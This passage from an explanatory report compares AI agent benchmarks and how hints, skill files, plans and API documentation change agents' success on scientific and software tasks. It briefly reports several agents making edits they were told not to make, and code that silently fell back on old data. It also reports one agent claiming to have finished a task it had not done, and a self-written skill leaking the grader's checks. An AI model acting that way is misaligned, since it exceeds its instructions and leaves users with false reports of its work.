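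The location hints seem to have helped with more than finding files. In the Entity Tracking task, the agent has to adapt an experiment to a model that handles both text and images. Without hints, Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands edited every file that the expert had edited, but every time their code failed to run. With location hints, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in all five runs and Claude 4 Sonnet in four of five. Since they had already found the right files without hints, they probably lacked some small detail about the new model.

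### Steps that suit one agent and not another

Claude 4 Sonnet's average stayed at 43%, but its results on individual tasks changed considerably. Adding the steps raised its successful runs from two to four on the Tree of Thoughts task and lowered them from four to one on Entity Tracking. Claude 4.5 Opus fell from five successes to none on Entity Tracking, where its code still ran each time but gave the wrong numbers. That task, one of twelve, accounts for 8 of the 12 points the model lost overall.

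Eight of the 14 agents did worse on Entity Tracking with the steps than with location hints alone, and none did better. Errors in the steps can't fully explain this, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands followed them successfully in all five runs. The steps did help some agents on Explain then Translate, where the agent has to measure the complexity of programs. No model in aider managed to do this without the steps, but six of the seven did at least once with them.

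Edwards and colleagues looked closely at a third case, an extension to a study of a model that plays the board game Othello. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands succeeded in all five runs without hints and all five with location hints, but in none when given the steps. The steps specified a helper function, which it used incorrectly. With less guidance, it had correctly written the same logic itself. Claude 4 Sonnet used the helper function correctly.

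A step-by-step hint removes the need to plan, but it describes the expert's solution, and an agent may be better at carrying out a different one. With an open query, the agent can choose the approach it handles best, and the hint can take away that choice.

### Expert knowledge and unfamiliar tools

An older benchmark, *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), had the same problem. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested models with API manuals.) Its 102 data analysis tasks come from 44 published papers in biology, chemistry, geography and psychology. The agent has to write a complete Python program from a short instruction that leaves out most of the method.

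For each task, scientists in the field supplied up to three pieces of knowledge that an agent might need. Each piece could explain a term, give a formula or show how to use a tool. In one task, the agent must train a model on a dataset called ClinTox to predict whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators have approved it. The added knowledge describes the dataset's contents and recommends a way of representing molecules, along with the library that provides it. The check only requires the model's predictions to reach a certain accuracy score, so an agent is free to ignore the recommendation.

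The headline result is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-debug, a simple harness that runs the program and returns any errors to the model. Its pass@3 score rose from 32.4% (33 tasks) to 34.3% (35 tasks).

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with self-debug | Without expert knowledge (%) | With expert knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@3 | 32.4 | 34.3 |
| Success rate | 22.9 | 27.8 |
| Programs that run and save their output, best of three runs | 92.2 | 86.3 |
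| Similarity to the reference program, best of three runs | 86.4 | 87.1 |

The success rate rose by almost five points, more than twice the gain in pass@3, so the knowledge seems to have helped mostly on tasks that the agent could already solve in at least one of three attempts.

Meanwhile, the share of programs that ran without errors fell by six percentage points. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. First, the experts often named specialised tools that the models did not know well. Without the experts' knowledge, the models used basic libraries and made few errors, but with the specialised tools they called functions incorrectly or called ones that don't exist. Second, on some tasks an agent without the knowledge did not know what to do and wrote a program that ran but did nothing useful, such as saving an empty figure. With the knowledge, it attempted the real analysis, which had more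 ways to go wrong.

The pattern holds for most of the other agents too. Chen and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and harness. When given expert knowledge, 14 of them produced a smaller share of programs that ran, while 10 solved more tasks and 7 solved fewer. The researchers left OpenAI's o1 out of their ranking because it does much more reasoning before it answers. With self-debug, o1 solved 42.2% of the tasks without expert knowledge and 41.2% with it.

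Scores have since risen, though less than one might expect. On the *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard kept by Princeton's HAL team, the best single-run score is 33.3%, from OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.1% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43.1% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2. Both results are from early 2026, and newer models would very likely do better. None of these scores comes with a paired comparison of runs with and without expert knowledge, so it isn't clear whether that knowledge would still help.

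Some of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. Moussa and colleagues corrected the instructions of nine tasks and the reference programs or results of three more, after an automatic auditing tool from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had flagged problems. Several instructions named the wrong input file. Another specified molecules in a standard chemical notation, while the grader checked for drug names. Expert knowledge about the method doesn't help an agent if the information about the goal is wrong. But the corrections changed most scores by only one or two tasks. Both agents just mentioned scored 45.1% on the corrected instructions, so the errors explain only a small part of the difficulty.

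### Scientific guidance and anchoring

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair and extend scientific software. Its 119 tasks come from 98 public projects in 20 fields, of which chemistry is the largest. In one example, a program gives different energies for two equivalent descriptions of the same crystal, and the agent has to make them agree. The agent can run some public tests while it works. Hidden tests then check other cases, and a task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

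There are three types of task. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the eight tested agents solved in a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, and the other two ran in Claude Code.

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 5 (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-driven (52 tasks) | Repair a known defect, given a description of the symptom | 38.5 | 26.9 | 34.6 |
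| Expert-exploratory (49) | Find and fix the unknown cause of an odd scientific result | 65.3 | 57.1 | 46.9 |
| Engineering-integration (18) | Connect several modules so that a whole calculation works | 27.8 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| All 119 | | 47.9 | 42.0 | 40.3 |

All three agents did better at the exploratory tasks than at repairing known defects. The two groups contain different problems, so this doesn't show that open-ended investigation is easier. Claude Opus 5 solved five of the 18 integration tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved eight, but 18 tasks are too few for a firm ranking.

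These results are from August 2026 and are probably already outdated. When Terminal-Bench released a separate set of scientific tasks, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard for the same set, GPT-6 Astra now has 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 has 63.3%.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of scientific guidance using the 91 tasks from which they could remove it without changing the software problem. The guidance included scientific principles, equations, properties that a correct result should have, diagnoses of the fault and suggested repairs. The version without guidance kept the objective, the symptoms, the input data and any definitions needed to make the task well defined. Most of what they removed is method information, but a property that the result should have is close to goal information, because an agent without it might not know what to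 check.

They ran two models once on each version.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without guidance | 33 of 91 | 15 of 91 |
| Solved with guidance | 29 of 91 | 21 of 91 |
| Solved only without guidance | 12 | 3 |
| Solved only with guidance | 8 | 9 |
| Average hidden-test score without guidance | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| Average hidden-test score with guidance | 74.1% | 62.5% |

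The guidance improved both models' average score on the hidden tests by about one point. With it, DeepSeek-V4-flash completely solved six more tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol completely solved four fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol also read slightly less text with guidance, while DeepSeek-V4-flash read about 50% more. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may benefit more from guidance, but two models are weak evidence for this.

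Either difference could be due to chance. If guidance had no effect, each task whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 to 8 would then occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as DeepSeek-V4-flash's 9 to 3 about one time in seven. Variation between runs probably explains some of the changes.

After reading individual GPT-5.6 Sol runs, Xu and colleagues suggest how guidance might both help and harm. In some runs, it gave the agent a constraint that the agent could not have inferred from the faulty code, such as how a formula should behave in an extreme case. In others, the agent seems to have accepted the supplied explanation too early and built its repair around it, which they call anchoring, or changed more of the program than necessary. Without the explanation, an agent would have had to work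 out the cause from the program's behaviour, and might have noticed evidence of a different cause.

The paper concludes that well-grounded guidance helps and poorly aligned guidance can anchor an agent on the wrong repair. This is plausible and fits what happened with the Othello task, but the experiment only compared runs with and without guidance. It did not compare good guidance with bad. A direct test would give agents sound guidance in some runs and subtly wrong guidance in others, and count how often they noticed the difference.

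### What remains hard once the agent has the method

The step-by-step hints in RExBench give agents most of the method, so the remaining failures help show where they struggle with the rest of the work. The breakdown below uses the published results for two of the agents in OpenHands, with 60 runs in each column.

| Outcome | Claude 4 Sonnet, no hints | Claude 4 Sonnet, all hints | GPT-5, no hints | GPT-5, all hints |
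|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 | 26 | 16 | 26 |
| Code ran but gave a wrong result | 21 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Code did not run successfully | 19 | 13 | 23 | 18 |

The hints reduced the number of runs that failed outright for both Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, but reduced the number of wrong results only for GPT-5. With all the hints, more than half of each agent's runs still failed.

Edwards and colleagues found that agents were less likely to succeed on tasks where the expert had changed more lines of code, while the size of the project and the number of citations to the paper made no significant difference. They also rated how hard it would be to fix 24 errors that led to wrong results. Sixteen needed only a small local change, such as a corrected setting or path. An agent that could run its own code might have found some of these.

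Other errors would have been hard to notice even then, because the outputs would look reasonable to a researcher who did not already know the answer. In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 both misused part of a language-processing library. Their code caught the resulting error and fell back on the original study's data, so the program finished normally without carrying out the extension. In another, GPT-5's code failed to read a complexity score and used zero instead, which reproduced the original paper's results.

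Agents also made unrequested changes, despite an instruction to leave everything else alone. GPT-5 once changed the path of an output file, so the grader could not find the results. Many of the errors that were harder to fix came from these edits. A more detailed description of the method doesn't prevent them, because the agent is doing extra work rather than misunderstanding the steps.

No agent solved either of two RExBench tasks in any of 420 runs. One of them, Reasoning or Reciting, requires repeating a study with a different, openly available model. Given all the hints, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5 in OpenHands wrote code that ran in all 15 attempts but gave the wrong result each time. These agents edited only 40% of the files that the expert had changed. They may have made some of the changes another way, but it looks as if they adapted part of the program and missed the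 rest.

Incomplete changes are common in SWE-bench Science as well. Xu and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the eight agents' 639 failures in their main experiment. Of these, 211 came from repairs that fixed one part of a program but missed other affected parts or did not fit with them. Another 177 came from a wrong or incomplete understanding of the science, 153 from repairs that worked only for the cases the agent had seen, and 98 from treating the symptom instead of the cause. Scientific guidance most directly addresses the 177 failures in understanding the science, which may be one reason it made so little difference overall.

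Newer models still have trouble with large scientific programs. *ScienceIDE* (2026) includes 85 difficult tasks in which agents have an hour to make coordinated changes while following a project's conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving 67.1%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63.1%.

Checking the result may be the hardest part. In SWE-bench Science, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.6% on the public tests but passed all the hidden tests on only 47.9% of the tasks. It could use the public tests to confirm that its repair worked on the examples it had, but it often did not look for others. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), agents reproduce published research, so much of the method is already settled. Modelling, execution and validation are scored separately, and all ten agents scored lowest on validation. GPT-6 Astra earned 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation, and it reached the 90% threshold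 for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks.

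## SkillsBench, LongCLI-Bench and Agent-Diff: guidance supplied beside the task

Three benchmarks from February 2026 keep the query fixed and vary the guidance supplied alongside it. SkillsBench supplies reusable instruction files, LongCLI-Bench supplies a plan, a human adviser or both, and Agent-Diff supplies documentation for the software the agent must operate. Average scores rose in all three, by 7 percentage points with documentation and by as much as 45 with a plan and an adviser together. The gains depended largely on whether the guidance contained something the agent could not have remembered or worked out.

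### Skill files and what they may contain

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, such as building pivot tables or reading financial filings. It must contain a text file named `SKILL.md` and can also contain scripts, templates or reference documents. At the start of a task, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the rest if the skill seems useful. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and public collections now list about two million skills.

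Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) released *SkillsBench* to measure whether skills help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the current version, 1.1, in a revised paper of the same name. According to the June announcement, which onusoz (2026) reposted, the team checked every task for errors, set aside those that relied on outside services and added new tasks.

If a skill contained the answer, the benchmark would only measure whether agents can copy. A skill must therefore explain how to approach a class of problems. It may not contain file names or paths from the task, the exact commands that solve it, numbers from its specification, or anything about the tests or expected outputs. Contributors must write the skills independently of the benchmark, and an automated check looks for leaks. The query never mentions a skill, so the agent has to notice that one applies.

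These rules exclude answers, but they allow more than method information. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks where skills helped most and found that some of the skills gave the exact file format that the grader inspects, which is goal information. Other facts are hard to classify as method or goal information. In one task, the agent has to use US Geological Survey river data to find stations at risk of flooding. The skill names the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the agency's standard way to estimate how rare a flood is, and the success rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with the skill. A hydrologist would know this convention, but an agent that picked another distribution could plan the whole analysis sensibly and still list the wrong stations.

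### Scores with and without curated skills

The first version compared three conditions. Without skills, the agent got only the query. With curated skills, it also got the folder of skills that human contributors had prepared for the task. In the self-written condition, it got no skills but was prompted to write down the relevant procedures before starting. Li and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks from 11 domains, in 7,308 valid runs. The table gives success rates.

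| Model and harness | No skills (%) | Curated skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 31.3 | 48.7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 22.0 | 45.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30.6 | 44.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 30.6 | 44.5 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 27.6 | 41.2 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 17.3 | 31.8 | 15.2 |
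| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 11.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 |

In SkillsBench, curated skills helped all seven agents and raised the average score from 24.3% to 40.6%. Version 1.1 used newer models and covered 87 tasks, 18 combinations of model and harness, and 9,396 runs. Skills raised its average from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 25.7 points (GLM 5.1).

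The harness affects how much skills help an agent. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%). With skills, it reached 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise gained more in Google's own harness.

The gain on an ordinary task is probably smaller than 16 or 17 points. Reviewers rejected submissions in which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain, and the benchmark's skills come from the top quarter for quality. Agents can also find the right skill easily when the folder holds only relevant ones. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran the tasks with irrelevant skills mixed in, or had the agent search a collection of 34,000 skills, and performance dropped substantially.

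Scores with skills have hardly risen since May, when GPT-5.5 reached 67%. On Vals AI's *SkillsBench* leaderboard (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led on 19 November with 69.8%, compared with 61.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. The leaderboard ranks runs with skills, so it doesn't alone show how much the skills raised each model's score.

### Domains, and tasks where skills hurt

The two versions sort their tasks into different domains, but seven of the categories appear in both.

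| Domain | Gain from curated skills, first version (points) | Gain, version 1.1 (points) | Tasks in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 21.9 | 28.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 13.9 | 24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 23.2 | 18.9 | 7 |
| Finance | 15.1 | 14.2 | 9 |
| Office work | 17.8 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 4.5 | 11.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics | 6.0 | 9.7 | 8 |

The largest gains in the first version were in healthcare (51.9 points) and manufacturing (41.9 points), neither of which is a separate category in version 1.1. In manufacturing, agents without skills succeeded in only 1% of runs. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where a model's training data contains few examples of the procedure. The small gains in software engineering and mathematics fit this explanation, since material on both is plentiful online. Some domains have as few as five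 tasks, though, so the order of the other domains could easily change.

Skills lowered the success rate on 16 of the 84 tasks in the first version and on 13 of the 87 in version 1.1. The largest drop in the first version was 39 percentage points, on a task about merging category trees. The largest drops in version 1.1 were 7.4 points each, on scheduling exams and on detecting stolen data in network traffic. Each is a difference of 4 runs out of the 54 in each condition, which could be due to chance.

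Individual runs are better evidence of harm than these averages. In some, the skill led the agent to use a heavy optimisation method when a simple one would have been enough. In others, a general recipe replaced a better approach that the agent used without the skill, or committed the agent to a tool it could not debug. RExBench's step-by-step hints similarly hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Othello task.

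Li and colleagues also conclude that short skills work better than long ones. Tasks with very long skill files gained 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium files. But only five tasks have very long files, and the comparison is across different tasks, so the complicated ones may need longer instructions. A paired test would compare a short and a long skill on the same task.

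### Skills that agents write for themselves

The gap between the first two conditions measures how much an agent gains from receiving a procedure. The self-written condition tests most directly whether the agent could have produced that procedure itself. An agent that plans well should be able to write a good procedure and follow it, so its score in this condition should approach its score with curated skills.

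In the first version, agents did not benefit from writing their own skills. The five agents that could run this condition averaged 21.0% with their own skills, 22.3% with none and 38.8% with curated ones. Li and colleagues found that agents often wrote advice too vague to use, such as a recommendation to process the data with pandas, a common Python library. On specialised tasks, agents often failed to realise that they needed specialised knowledge.

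The small difference between 21.0% and 22.3% is not surprising, because an agent without skills can already plan as it works, and writing down what it knows gives it no new information. The shortfall of almost 18 points against curated skills is more informative, but it combines the effects of weak planning and missing knowledge. An agent cannot work out by planning, for example, which flood distribution an agency prefers.

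For version 1.1, Li and colleagues split writing the skills and solving the task into two agent sessions. The first inspects the task and writes skills without solving it. The second gets the ordinary query and those skills, but none of the first session's reasoning.

| Model and harness | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Curated skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
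| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did clearly worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. In 10 of 12 audited runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving session never opened or mentioned the skills. Unread skills should leave the score about where it was without them, so something other than harmful procedures must account for much of the 11-point drop. Missing runs could explain at most one point of the drop for Codex and three for Gemini CLI.

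The Claude Code runs had a different fault because both sessions worked in the same environment. In one task, the first session used up the run while writing its skill. It had already produced a correct result, but had put it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. In another task, Claude Code's own skill succeeded where the curated one failed, but only because the first session had written into it the exact page elements that the grader checks.

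One failure that looks like the result of a bad procedure came from an ambiguous task. The agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object from its coordinates, and its skill gave the units as millimetres, with no caveat. In the solving session, the agent converted the coordinates on that basis and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the grader to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the curated skill had been supplying information about the goal that the task left out.

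*SkillGenBench* (2026) raises the further objection that the agent writes these skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so the condition does not test whether it can write reusable ones. This matters more for building a library of skills than for judging independent planning, where the aim is to see whether the agent can produce a procedure for the task at hand.

Agents can write useful skills if they can test them first. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave an agent scored practice runs, let it work out why its attempts had failed, and had it revise its skill up to four times. A separate reviewing agent could reject a revision. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the skills and used them. On 83 SkillsBench tasks the results were:

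| Skills available to GPT-6 Luna in Codex | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Written by the agent before it starts | 42.9 |
| Curated by people | 56.4 |
| Revised by the agent after practice runs | 60.7 |

The agent's revised skills beat the human ones by about four points. The second row repeats the earlier finding with a newer model, so the improvement comes from practice and feedback, not just from having a stronger model write the skills. Scored runs let the agent discover facts about the data and the grader that it could not have anticipated. The first paper's claim that effective skills need human expertise is therefore too strong, although an agent facing a new query usually has no scored practice runs to learn from.

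### Plans and advice on long tasks

Unlike a skill, which covers a class of tasks, a plan is for a single task. *LongCLI-Bench* tests plans on programming tasks long enough to need them. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 958 computer science assignments and 50 real workflows, and discarded those that Codex could already do or that were hard to grade. The 20 remaining tasks have about 100 source files on average, and each would take an expert more than 16 hours. The agent edits files and runs programs by typing commands in a command line. A requirements document states what the software must do and where it must be for the tests to find it.

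Without help, the best agents passed 16.7% of runs. Feng and colleagues then tried three kinds of help with two agents:

- **Plan injection.** Before the agent starts, it receives the key steps of a plan, without any specific code.
- **Interactive guidance.** The agent may ask a person for help up to three times. The person explains the next steps and the route ahead, but refuses requests for code.
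- **Self-correction.** The agent tries the task, sees feedback from the tests, and tries again, for three rounds in all.

| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex: success rate (%) | Minutes per task | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code: success rate (%) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| Self-correction | 40.0 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 43.8 |
| Plan | 41.7 | 10.7 | 58.3 | 15.4 |
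| Interactive guidance | 45.0 | 25.9 | 58.3 | 39.6 |
| Plan and interactive guidance | 50.0 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 35.4 |

Feng and colleagues' results don't support their abstract's claim that the gains from self-correction are marginal and those from human help significantly higher. Self-correction added 25 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38 for Claude Opus 4.6, while a plan added 27 and 42. If each figure covers 60 runs, as in the main experiment, the plan's lead over self-correction is one run for GPT-5.3-Codex and two for Claude Opus 4.6.

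The plan's main advantage is speed. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 58% in one 15-minute attempt, whereas three rounds of self-correction took 44 minutes. This supports the view that these agents often fail because they choose a poor approach at the start, and that they can follow a good one once they have it.

Still, test feedback helped almost as much without containing a plan. It tells the agent which requirements its program fails to meet, which is closer to information about the goal. With that feedback, the agents found workable methods for many tasks they had failed, but ordinary users seldom have a complete set of tests to provide it. Agents given a plan still asked for advice more than twice per task on average, only slightly less often than those without one, and between 38% and 50% of runs failed even with both a plan and advice.

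The experiment also lacks a condition like SkillsBench's self-written skills, in which the agent writes its own plan and then carries it out. Without that condition, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from having any explicit plan and how much from a person's better judgement.

### How early the runs stall

A task's step score is the share of its new requirements that the finished program meets. Feng and colleagues report that most runs stall below 30%, but the share of runs below 30% averages exactly half across the nine agents in the main experiment. It ranges from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in OpenHands, and exceeds half for only four agents. Few runs failed narrowly, with between 5% and 15% scoring at least 80% but below 100%.

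An agent can get a low step score without stopping early. The score counts working requirements, and later steps often depend on earlier ones, so hours of work after an early mistake can earn no credit. When Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, they found few simple coding errors. Agents often made a superficial repair, ran the same command and got the same error, repeating this until they ran out of steps. Some mistook a problem in the environment for a bug in their code. Others met new requirements but broke features that had worked before. A plan can prevent a bad start, but an agent needs a separate ability to recognise when the plan has failed.

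All of these results come from models of early 2026 or before, and today's agents would probably stall less often.

### API documentation, given and withheld

Documentation gives an agent less direction than a plan does, because it describes the available operations but leaves the agent to choose among them. *Agent-Diff*, by Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), measures how much documentation helps an agent. Its 224 tasks involve four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that sends requests to a service's API, the interface through which other programs use the service. Each operation has its own address, called an endpoint.

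The services are replicas, so every run starts from the same state. The grader compares the service's database before and after the run. All the required changes must be there, and any unexpected change, such as deleting the wrong file, counts as a failure. An agent can therefore use any sequence of requests that meets these conditions.

Pysklo and colleagues ran nine models three times on each task in each of three conditions, keeping the request the same. In the first, the agent had only general instructions and the service's name and address, so it had to discover the endpoints by trying them. In the second, it also had the documentation for that service, and in the third, it had the documentation for all four services. The table shows the average change in success rate compared with no documentation.

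| Service | Documentation for that service (points) | Documentation for all four (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Box | +14.0 | +14.8 |
| Google Calendar | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| Linear | +6.3 | +4.1 |
| Slack | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| All tasks | +7.0 | +6.8 |

The second measure, which gives partial credit and gives more weight to tasks with many checks, rose by only 2.4 points with the relevant documentation, a difference that could be due to chance. Pysklo and colleagues infer that documentation mostly helps agents finish simpler tasks. Even without documentation, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed 76% of the tasks.

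Models can do this partly because they have memorised the documentation. In July 2025 Box added endpoints for "hubs", collections of shared content, too late for most of the models' training data. Documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on the 13 tasks that involve hubs, and by 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral-2512 each gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the rest. A small gain from documentation on a well-known service may therefore reflect memorisation rather than an ability to work without documentation.

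More documentation sometimes lowered scores. On Linear, the average partial-credit score was 4.0 points lower with the documentation for all four services than with none, and GPT-OSS-120B's was 14.9 points lower. With Linear's documentation alone, the average was 1.7 points higher than with none. The same pages also affected models differently. With the Calendar documentation, Qwen3-VL gained 12.3 points of partial credit and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.9.

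In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather research files into a new Box hub. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called collections, got empty responses and reported that it had finished. With documentation, it created the hub, searched for the folder, added the files and checked the result. The second run shows that the agent could plan and check its work once it knew that hubs existed, although the first run alone would suggest that it could do neither.

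The same thing seems to have happened more widely. Pysklo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine tested models, label the errors in 4,032 runs. When agents had the relevant documentation, the share of runs with reasoning failures fell by 26 percentage points, a larger drop than for any other type of error. This suggests that many apparent reasoning failures were due to missing knowledge of the software, although a model's labels are an uncertain guide to why a run failed.

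## The SWE-bench family: open descriptions graded by tests that expect particular names

Agent-Diff accepts any method that produces the right result, but SWE-bench and its successors mostly grade with tests that a project's developers wrote for their own fix. Those tests often call functions by name. If the query leaves out such a name, a correct solution that uses a different one can fail. Benchmark builders have tried discarding these tasks, adding the names to the query, and writing different tests.

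### From a GitHub issue to a query

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss software projects. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an issue, and a developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such pairs into benchmark items. The issue is the query, and the project as it stood before the change is the environment. Developers often add tests along with a fix, so the pull request supplies both the reference solution and the hidden tests.

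The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Of these, they kept only those where at least one test failed without the rest of the change and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue has 195 words, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' fix changes 33 lines.

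Most of these queries are open, since people who report a bug often don't know how to fix it, but some include a suggested fix. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a similar benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, used an auditing agent to hide the implementation hints in 56 of its task descriptions. SWE-bench tasks are also documented tasks, because the fixes are public on GitHub.

In the original experiments, a search program chose which files to show the models, which did not explore the project themselves. Claude 2, the best model, solved 1.96% of the tasks this way. It solved 4.8% when it was instead shown the files that the developers had edited, which hinted at where to make the change.

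### A correct solution that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of an unstated name. Pyreverse draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue reports that it ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The issue's example has the parameter `a: str = None`, which the user would like the diagram to show as "something like" `a : String`.

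Suppose an agent finds the function that collects the details for the diagram and adds a few lines there to read the type hint. The type now appears in the diagram, so the user's problem is solved. The developers, however, had put this logic in a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports along with two other functions. Python can't find that name in the agent's version, so the import raises an error and the agent fails before any test in the file runs.

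The tests require a name that appears in neither the issue nor the old code, so an agent that has never seen the fix can only guess it.

Tests can also require a message, value or feature that the description doesn't mention. The next table has examples from OpenAI's audit, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) and *Arctic-SWE* (2026).

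| Task | Problem in the issue | Unstated requirement in the tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14520 | The code ignores a setting called `copy` | A warning that the setting will disappear, in the exact words the developers agreed on later | OpenAI |
| django-16667 | A date field crashes if the year, month or day is very large | The function must return the text `0-0-0` | Aggarwal and Hu |
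| sympy-18199 | A function misses one solution of an equation | Fixes for two other issues that the same pull request resolved | OpenAI |
| walinuxagent-951 | The help text omits an option | The function `usage()` must return the help text, although it previously only printed it | *Arctic-SWE* |

### SWE-bench Verified: removing unfair tasks

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how well the issue specified the problem, and again from 0 to 3 on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A 0 on the first scale meant that the issue made clear what a solution needed, and a 0 on the second meant that the tests covered all possible solutions. The highest of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or 3 on either scale meant that the fault was serious enough to discard the task.

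The developers flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. The first two shares add up to 99.4%, so at least 31% of the tasks had both faults. At least 22.8% had unfair tests even though the issue was specified well enough, so clearer issues alone would not have solved the problem.

OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

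This approach doesn't change the query, so the agent gets no extra method information, but it narrows the set of tasks. The filter is likely to keep a bug report with a failing example, because the example also determines what the tests check. It is more likely to remove a request for a new feature, which developers could build in many ways.

### Unstated names and memorised fixes

Many unfair tests remained after the filtering. By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked features that the issue didn't mention.

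The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. It does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found hard. If no agent could solve those 82 tasks by fair means, the highest fair score would be about 84%.

Some models solved such tasks anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the fact that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from its training data.

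OpenAI then looked for more signs of contamination, which occurs when a model sees benchmark tasks or their solutions during training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task after GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's identifier. These examples show that the models had memorised some tasks, but not how much memorisation raised their scores.

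Contamination especially distorts scores when the tests require a name that the query doesn't state, because a model that has memorised the fix doesn't have to guess the name. Its higher score then reflects memory, although the query appears to test independent planning. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro: adding the missing details

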